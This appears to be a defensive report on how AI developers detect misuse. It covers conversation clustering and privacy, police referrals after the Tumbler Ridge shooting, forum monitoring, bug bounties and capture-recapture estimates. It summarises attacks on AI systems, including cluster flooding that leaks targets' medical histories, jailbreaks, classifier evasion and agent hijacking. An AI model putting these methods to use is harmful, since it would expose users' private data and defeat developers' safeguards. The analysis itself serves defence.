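Analysts can learn what many people are doing by studying groups of conversations instead of reading individual ones. Anthropic's Clio prompts its models to leave names and other private details out of their summaries of conversations. A summary can still identify someone without naming her, for example by mentioning the divorce of the only vet in a small town. The research version of Clio therefore also drops small clusters of conversations.

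A minimum cluster size hides small, new patterns, which early detection is meant to find. If reviewers see only clusters of 25 or more conversations, they will miss a new pattern that appears in 10, however harmful it is. If the landlord ring holds 10 conversations a day and software analyses each day separately, reviewers won't see the ring while it stays that size. If the software pools three days, the cluster reaches 30 conversations and reviewers can see it nine days before a member sells the method.

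That assumes the software analyses all the traffic and puts the ring's conversations in one cluster. With a 1% sample, the ring contributes one conversation every ten days, and reaching the minimum of 25 would take about 250 days. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, the ring would need about 2,500 conversations in that time to reach the minimum. A developer therefore has to choose its retention period, sampling rate and minimum cluster size together.

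Setting the minimum cluster size by accounts instead of conversations would protect privacy better, since 25 conversations may all come from one user. It would also hide a single account running a large fraud. Anthropic's practice of keeping small clusters for safety work seems to me the right choice for early detection, but it means that the privacy of ordinary users with unusual interests depends on the discretion of a few employees instead of on being grouped with many other users.

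Large clusters can leak private information too. An attacker who wants to learn about one person's chat can plant dozens of similar chats, so that the cluster meets the minimum size but consists almost entirely of the attacker's text and the target's. *CLIOPATRA* tested this attack on a version of Clio with a minimum cluster size of 50, using invented medical conversations. An attacker who knew a target's basic demographics and one symptom could recover the target's medical history from Clio's output in 39% of cases. The rate approached 100% when other models ran the system and the attacker knew more about the target beforehand. A language model that checked the output for private details missed major leaks.

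The attack works only if the attacker can read the summaries. Outsiders see only the small part Anthropic publishes, so the immediate danger is lower than 39% suggests. The danger would be higher if a developer shared its cluster summaries with other companies to help them find new misuse.

Differential privacy, which Google uses in its Urania system, gives a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker knows. Including one person's data makes any result at most *e*^ε times as likely, where ε is a number the developer chooses. If ε is 0.1, the result is at most about 11% more likely. For a group of ten people, the limit is *e*^(10 × 0.1), or about 2.7 times as likely, so a cluster that would appear 1% of the time without a ten-person scam ring's data would appear at most 2.7% of the time with it. A larger ε would reveal the ring more often, but it would weaken everyone else's protection by the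 same amount.

### When a flag reaches the police

Being reported to the police is a far more serious consequence of monitoring for a user than having a stranger read a chat. The best-known case began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described gun violence scenarios, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI classified them as "furtherance of violent activities".

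OpenAI staff reviewed the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but decided against it. Global News reports that they had not identified "credible or imminent planning". Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* repeats a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the chats and some wanted to call the police. Edelson is a plaintiffs' law firm, so its reading of the decision is partisan. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself.

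OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It learned later, and only after police had named the shooter, that she had evaded its ban with a second account, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Stricter identity checks might have revealed the account earlier, but every other user would have had to go through them too.

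In a letter to the Canadian government on 26 February, OpenAI said it had made its threshold for referrals more flexible some months earlier. It said it would have reported the account under the newer rules, according to The Logic's quotation of the letter, and it promised direct contacts with the Canadian police. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister asked the company the following week to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year. The company can do such a review only if it has kept the messages for a year, so demands for better reporting can become demands for longer retention.

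A lower threshold also sends the police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. For example, reviewers might see 1,000 accounts a year in which someone dwells on violence, and five of these people might go on to attack somebody. If the reviewers refer 50 accounts, including three of the five attackers, the police investigate 47 harmless people. If they refer all 1,000, the police investigate all five attackers and 995 harmless people, some of whom were writing fiction or describing a frightening thought they had no one else to tell. Others may learn from this not to mention such thoughts, which would leave the developer with less to detect.

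OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but published no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Its regular reports are due to start in early 2027. The most useful addition would be the number of referrals in which the police found a real threat. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the new threshold is too low or still too high.

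Opinion in Canada is divided over what should follow. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes want the law on online harms to cover consumer chatbots, citing Tumbler Ridge and the sexualised images made with Grok. Critics of wider reporting duties fear these would turn AI companies into a surveillance service, and prefer published rules that apply equally to every company. I find the critics persuasive that published rules should come first, because a government that doesn't know how companies decide what to report has little basis for telling them to report more.

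British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September, and its attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and OpenAI is challenging that order in court (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). The commissioner's office warns the public that a company may share what people type into a chatbot without their knowledge (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC, *About generative AI tools*).

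### Collecting posts from forums

People who post on a forum usually have no contract with the AI developer that collects their posts. Under the GDPR, a public post is still personal data if someone can link it to a person, and a username may be enough. The law can also apply to a developer outside Europe that monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Such a developer would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", the legal ground Google cites for detecting abuse in Gemini chats. It would need to show that it can't reach its aim with less data, and that the aim outweighs the effect on the posters.

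Two further rules make it harder to monitor criminal forums. Companies may process data about criminal offences only under official control or where a law specifically allows it, and a spreadsheet of usernames with the frauds they discuss could well count as such data. A company must also normally tell people that it holds their data. Covert monitoring would depend on the exceptions for cases where telling them would take disproportionate effort or defeat the purpose of collecting the data.

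American law is looser about copying public pages, but a platform's terms can still forbid it. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, an appeals court found in 2022 that copying public profiles probably didn't break the federal anti-hacking law. Later that year, a lower court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Discord's terms also forbid scraping without permission. A developer that ignores such terms has weaker grounds to complain when resellers violate the developer's terms.

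Closed groups are a harder case because their members expect some privacy and an investigator gets in by lying. In its guidance, the US Justice Department treats inventing a persona as a much smaller legal risk than posing as a real person without consent or logging in with a stolen password. The deception also raises a concern beyond legal risk, because the forum members DarkBot questioned had no idea they were helping with research. This seems justified to me for a group that sells fraud scripts, but I doubt it is for a Discord server where teenagers swap jailbreaks for fun.

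Monitoring mostly exposes people who are not serious criminals. In the JailbreakHub data, for example, most accounts that shared a jailbreak did so only once. Criminal forums also contain the stolen records of people who have never visited them, and a program that saves every attachment will collect those records. Studying the harm can expose victims again. For example, AI Forensics ran pictures of women and children through a commercial AI model to count Grok's sexualised images.

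Developers can reduce these privacy risks without losing much early warning. Software can replace each username with a code computed from a secret key, so the same person always gets the same code. Analysts can then count how many people are discussing a method without knowing who they are. One member of staff can hold the key and use it when investigators need to match a seller to an account. The software can also skip attachments and delete rejected posts once someone has read the weekly sample. Hiring an intelligence firm doesn't remove these problems, so the contract should specify how the firm obtains its posts and when it deletes them.

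### Bounties, testers and academic papers

Bounty hunters and trusted testers mostly attack a model from their own accounts, with requests they made up. They choose to send in these conversations, so the developer learns about a jailbreak without reading anyone else's. The testers themselves give up the most privacy. 0DIN, for example, asks for proof of identity before it pays, which may put off people under governments that punish hacking research.

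Reports still sometimes expose other people's private information. A tester who hijacks an agent may see a real user's email, and an informant who reports a scam ring may attach its victims' messages. Bounty rules can require testers to use dummy accounts, stop as soon as they reach someone else's data, and delete what they have copied, but not everyone who seeks a reward follows the rules. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker who was stealing companies' data and extorting them also claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims.

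Academic studies vary more in how much they affect privacy. Hussain's surveillance requests to ChatGPT involved no other users, but studies of real conversations or Discord posts can involve thousands of people who never agreed to take part. Participants in Gressel and colleagues' study agreed to take part, but believed that both of their chat partners were human. A university ethics board can weigh such deception in advance, while a company's threat investigators usually have no equivalent review.

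Following up on a report may intrude on privacy more than the report itself, because the developer has to search its logs to find out whether anyone has already used the jailbreak. For the Amazon method, that search would have returned many programmers' harmless conversations. Staff can limit the intrusion by having software count the matches first, and by opening conversations only from accounts that show some other sign of misuse.

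## Comparing the sources and dividing effort among them

No source of warnings is best at everything, so a developer with limited staff has to decide where to look first. In the table below, M marks findings that outside researchers measured or documented, D marks developers' reports about their own systems, and J marks judgements from the available evidence.

| Source | Timeliness | Coverage | False alarms | Privacy cost | What it finds first |
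|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse telemetry | Possible from the first harmful use (J) | Own services only; one detector caught 10% and 14% of two unfamiliar attacks (M) | 0.05% of traffic flagged in Anthropic's trial (D) | High: nearly every user's conversations (J) | Coordinated accounts (D) |
| Community monitoring | Reddit and Discord about 23 days ahead of prompt websites in 2023 (M) | Methods that people share or sell where outsiders can read (J) | About 16% of one hacking-alert system's warnings (M) | Medium: posts by people who aren't customers (J) | Jailbreaks and scam tools for sale (J) |
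| Bug bounties | Before any harm, if held before release (J) | Whatever the rules reward (J) | Many weak reports in open programmes (J) | Low (J) | Universal jailbreaks (D) |
| Trusted testers | A jailbreak of Fable 5 within hours, apparently before release (D) | Mainly national security dangers (J) | Few (J) | Very low (J) | Complex jailbreaks and gaps in moderation (D) |
| Academic disclosure | From no notice to at least six weeks before publication (M) | Methods that suit a publishable study (J) | Few (J) | Depends on the study (J) | New classes of attack (J) |

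Sixteen of the 25 cells are judgements, including the whole privacy column. The measured cells are also less reliable than they look, because two are based on jailbreaks from 2023 and one on a system built to spot hacking threats.

Web browsers provide better evidence that the sources complement one another. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) compared thousands of reports of security flaws in Chromium and Firefox. Outside bug hunters and the companies' own teams reported significantly different types of flaw. The flaws that attackers exploited were different again. All the Chromium flaws known to have been exploited affected the versions that ordinary people use, compared with 79% of the flaws that outsiders reported, though the comparison included only 37 exploited flaws. If AI misuse is similar, a developer that drops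 one source can't make up for it by putting more effort into another.

### Who gave the first warning

The next table sorts 20 documented cases by the first known warning, separating misuse that was already happening from weaknesses reported before any known misuse.

| First known warning | Misuse already happening | Weakness reported first |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse telemetry | 6: three networks found with Clio, the chikungunya platform, the 2025 espionage campaign, the Russian drone software | 0 |
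| People watching public platforms | 2: the Super-AI bot, Grok's image edits | 0 |
| Another company | 1: the Poipet scam network | 1: Amazon's method for Fable 5 |
| Trusted testers | 0 | 3: UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, the disguised exchanges that fooled Anthropic's classifiers |
| Bug bounties | 0 | 1: the universal jailbreak in Anthropic's public challenge |
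| Academic disclosure | 0 | 2: many-shot jailbreaking (for Anthropic's rivals), boundary point jailbreaking |
| Unknown | 4: GTG-15001, Date Bait, False Witness, OpenAI's Telegram malware case | 0 |

Telemetry gave the first warning in six of the nine misuse cases where the source of that warning is known. That almost certainly overstates its importance, because all six cases come from Anthropic, which chose what to publish and could only report misuse it had noticed.

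Some of the six may also have begun with a tip. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected that campaign in mid-September 2025, which is more detail than most accounts give. For the drone software, Anthropic credits "internal investigations into suspected weapons development", but such an investigation could start with a call from a government.

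Secrecy adds to the bias. Suppose a developer learns of 100 misuse patterns in a year, half from its own telemetry and half from outsiders. It publishes ten of the first group but only two of the second, because testers and bounty hunters have signed confidentiality agreements. Telemetry would then account for 83% of the published cases, but only 50% of all the cases the developer learned of.

Outsiders' warnings about misuse mostly become known when the misuse itself is easy to see, as it was on Super-AI's open Telegram channel and in Grok's public replies. The Grok warning may also have come much earlier than the complaints of 24 December. According to Deepfake Watch, The Midas Project, an oversight group, says it told xAI in August 2025 that Grok was "essentially a nudification tool waiting to be exploited". The edit button did not exist yet, so the warning was about the product rather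 than the specific pattern of misuse. If it counts, xAI had at least four months' warning instead of at most eight days, and it failed more at responding than at detecting.

### Estimating what every source misses

A developer can use the overlap between two sources to estimate how many methods both have missed. Biologists count animals this way, and *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. You catch 41 frogs in a pond, band them and let them go. A week later you catch 62, and six of them have bands. If bands are as common in the second catch as in the whole pond, there are 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424 frogs. A version of the formula that works better for small samples gives 377.

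The same calculation works for misuse, here with invented figures. In one month, forum monitoring finds 40 methods and a bounty finds 30, with 12 found by both. The bounty has therefore found 30% of the forum methods. If it finds 30% of all methods too, the total is

40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

The developer knows of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 methods, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The small-sample formula gives a total of 97.

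The estimate depends on four assumptions:

- a method that one source finds is no more or less likely to turn up in the other;
- all methods are equally easy to find;
- no methods appear or die out during the month;
- staff can tell when two reports describe the same method.

The first two are the least realistic, because some methods are famous and everyone finds them. Suppose 180 methods are actually in circulation, of which 30 are prominent and 150 obscure:

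| Methods | In circulation | Found on forums | Found by the bounty | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 30 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Obscure | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| All | 180 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The bottom row contains the same 40, 30 and 12 as before, so the estimate is still 100. But 122 methods remain undiscovered, nearly three times as many as the developer thinks. Most of the overlap consists of prominent methods, so the bounty appears to find 30% of all methods when it finds only 17%.

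Geer cites a partial remedy from a 1993 paper on software design, which is to group the flaws by how easy they are to find and estimate each group separately. Here that gives 30 prominent methods and 150 obscure ones, which add up to the correct total. However, the estimate for obscure methods depends on an overlap of only two. If the overlap had happened to be three, the estimate would have been 100, and if it had been one, 300.

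Since 1992, software engineers have used the overlap in the faults that different inspectors find in a document to estimate how many faults remain, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Their estimates tend to be too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, proposed correcting the estimates with a factor based on experience, which an AI developer doesn't have yet.

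The browser data may explain why the estimates are low. Atefi and colleagues found that when a second person reported the same flaw, they often did so within days of the first report. They concluded that only a limited number of flaws were easy to find, while others could stay hidden for a long time. Only about 9% of the flaws in the browsers' public versions had a second independent finder.

Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If staff record one method under two names, they can miss a match between the sources. Missing four of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 150. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how biologists know this problem from genetic samples, where a misread sample creates a "ghost" animal that nobody ever catches again.

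Sources that cover different places have the same effect. *A different cup of TI?* compared two leading sellers of threat intelligence on 22 threat actors that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of their technical indicators overlapped. Two lists of 1,000 indicators with 30 in common would imply a total of about 33,000, but that estimate would be too high if the sellers were watching different parts of the internet.

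A developer also can't tell from the result whether the estimate has failed. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlapping logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken without leaving a record. In a live test, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. But when a simulation made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that one of them could never see, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, though it was hardly any wider. Staff should therefore check, before calculating an estimate, whether one source feeds another, for example because bounty hunters read the same forums.

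A simpler estimate needs only one source. If 200 reports of misuse arrive in a month and 30 of them describe a method that nobody else reported, the chance that the next report describes an unknown method is at most about 30 / 200, or 15%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tested this rule on artificial software defects, and the average estimate was never below the true figure. The estimate measures how often people encounter unknown methods, so a rare but dangerous method barely affects it.

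Neither calculation covers methods that no source could find, such as a script that a fraud ring keeps secret and runs on its own computers.

### Signs that detection is failing

The most useful single measure is the share of confirmed patterns that the developer first learned of from the press, the police or a regulator, because its own sources missed them. However, if a tester had already reported one of these patterns in an email that nobody read, the failure was in triage rather than detection.

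This measure is easy to manipulate. A team that adds 20 trivial patterns from its own logs cuts the share from 20% to 10% without finding anything important sooner. Calculating the share separately for each level of a severity scale, such as the one Anthropic drafted for hacking jailbreaks, would make these additions obvious.

Planted tests let a developer estimate how often its detection team misses misuse, which is hard to learn from real cases because the missed ones go uncounted. A few staff invent a harmless imitation of a misuse pattern, run it from ordinary-looking accounts without telling the detection team, and record whether and how quickly the team finds it. These tests take a lot of work, so developers can run only a few. If the team finds four of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%. Even so, a series of quarterly tests is better evidence of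 how well detection works than the number of banned accounts, which rises both when misuse increases and when detection improves.

A fall in misuse can also mislead, because threat actors move to other models. Anthropic saw employees of the Chinese company Zhipu give up on extracting hacking abilities from Claude Fable 5 and switch to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival's model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker. A developer monitoring only Fable 5 would have thought it had stopped the misuse completely.

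A developer should also test a fix on every route to the model. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of sampled Grok images on X showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. But people could still make far more explicit images on Grok's own website and app.

The last measure, which tracks privacy, is the number of harmless users' conversations that staff open for each pattern they confirm. If that number doubles while the press share stays the same, the extra reading has not helped.

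### Three developers

How a developer should divide its effort depends mainly on whether it can see how people use its model and on how many staff it has. The percentages below are judgements meant as starting points. They cover finding misuse but not repairing safeguards.

| Source | Large developer, hosted models | Small developer, hosted model | Developer of downloadable models |
|---|---|---|---|
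| Abuse telemetry | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Community monitoring | 20% | 10% | 35% |
| Bug bounties | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Trusted testers | 10% | 10% | 35% |
| Academic and other outside reports | 10% | 30% | 15% |

**A large developer with hosted models** should first build tools that link accounts and compare activity across them, since each conversation in a well-run fraud looks harmless on its own. Its next priority should be investigators who can follow a lead from a coding account to a chat account. It probably already has classifiers for weapons and hacking, so additional money should go to detecting fraud and other misuse that needs no jailbreak.

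The developer should buy forum posts but not rely on one seller, since the two sellers in the threat-intelligence study overlapped so little. It could try two firms for three months and count the useful methods each supplied first, which would be more informative than the firms' marketing. It should also share scam indicators with messaging services and app stores, which see the victims' side of scams.

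Developers also have to shift effort when they release a model. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards by moving people from other teams. Detection staff will need similar help in the first week after a release, when jailbreakers are busiest.

If the share of new misuses that this developer first learns about from the press doesn't fall from year to year, that would be a clear sign of failure. Another would be if searches of its logs keep showing that misuses began weeks before the first warning, because the developer had the evidence and missed it.

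**A small developer with a hosted model** may have only two or three people to detect misuse. It should first set up a reporting address that somebody reads every day, and then count blocked requests per account, which doesn't require storing any text. After that, one person can review a sample of suspicious accounts each week.

A small developer should buy collections of known jailbreaks and run them against its model every month. Commercial threat intelligence is probably too expensive, and a cash bounty could attract more machine-written reports than a staff of two can review. Sharing information matters more for a small developer than for a large one. It can accept reports through a common form such as FLARE-AI's and ask larger rivals for warnings, offering its own findings in return.

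A company that finds six methods of misuse a year has too few to compare for overlap estimates to help. It can look for simpler signs of failure, such as a report that goes unread for more than a day or a published jailbreak that still works on its model a month after other companies have blocked it. If the company mostly hears about misuse from its cloud provider or from angry customers, its own monitoring isn't working.

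**A developer that releases weights** has little or no telemetry and can't fix copies already downloaded. A warning after release can improve only the next version, so the developer should put most of its effort in before release. Trusted testers should get the actual weights and enough time to attack them as a criminal would, including by retraining the model to remove its refusals. The developer can also run a bounty on a hosted preview before release.

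After release, forums become the main source. Hughes and colleagues found that once jailbreaks for hosted models had become short-lived, forum users turned to sharing established ones for models they could run offline. Those models never change, so the jailbreaks keep working, but they were slower and much less capable than hosted ones. A developer whose next model is far more capable should expect more interest from the same people.

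A developer of downloadable models can get some usage data from other companies. Cloud companies that host the model could report how many accounts they banned and why, without sharing any conversations. Developers of hosted models also sometimes see misuse of downloadable ones. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user in China built electronic-warfare software with Claude while running a second model on an internal network. An agreement to share such sightings would take little effort.

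A lack of known incidents means almost nothing for this developer. A better test is to collect the jailbreaks that people post in the three months after release and check how many the testers had already reported. If the testers had reported only 5 of 20, the testing before release was too short or too narrow. The developer should then try the other 15 on the next version before anyone can download it.
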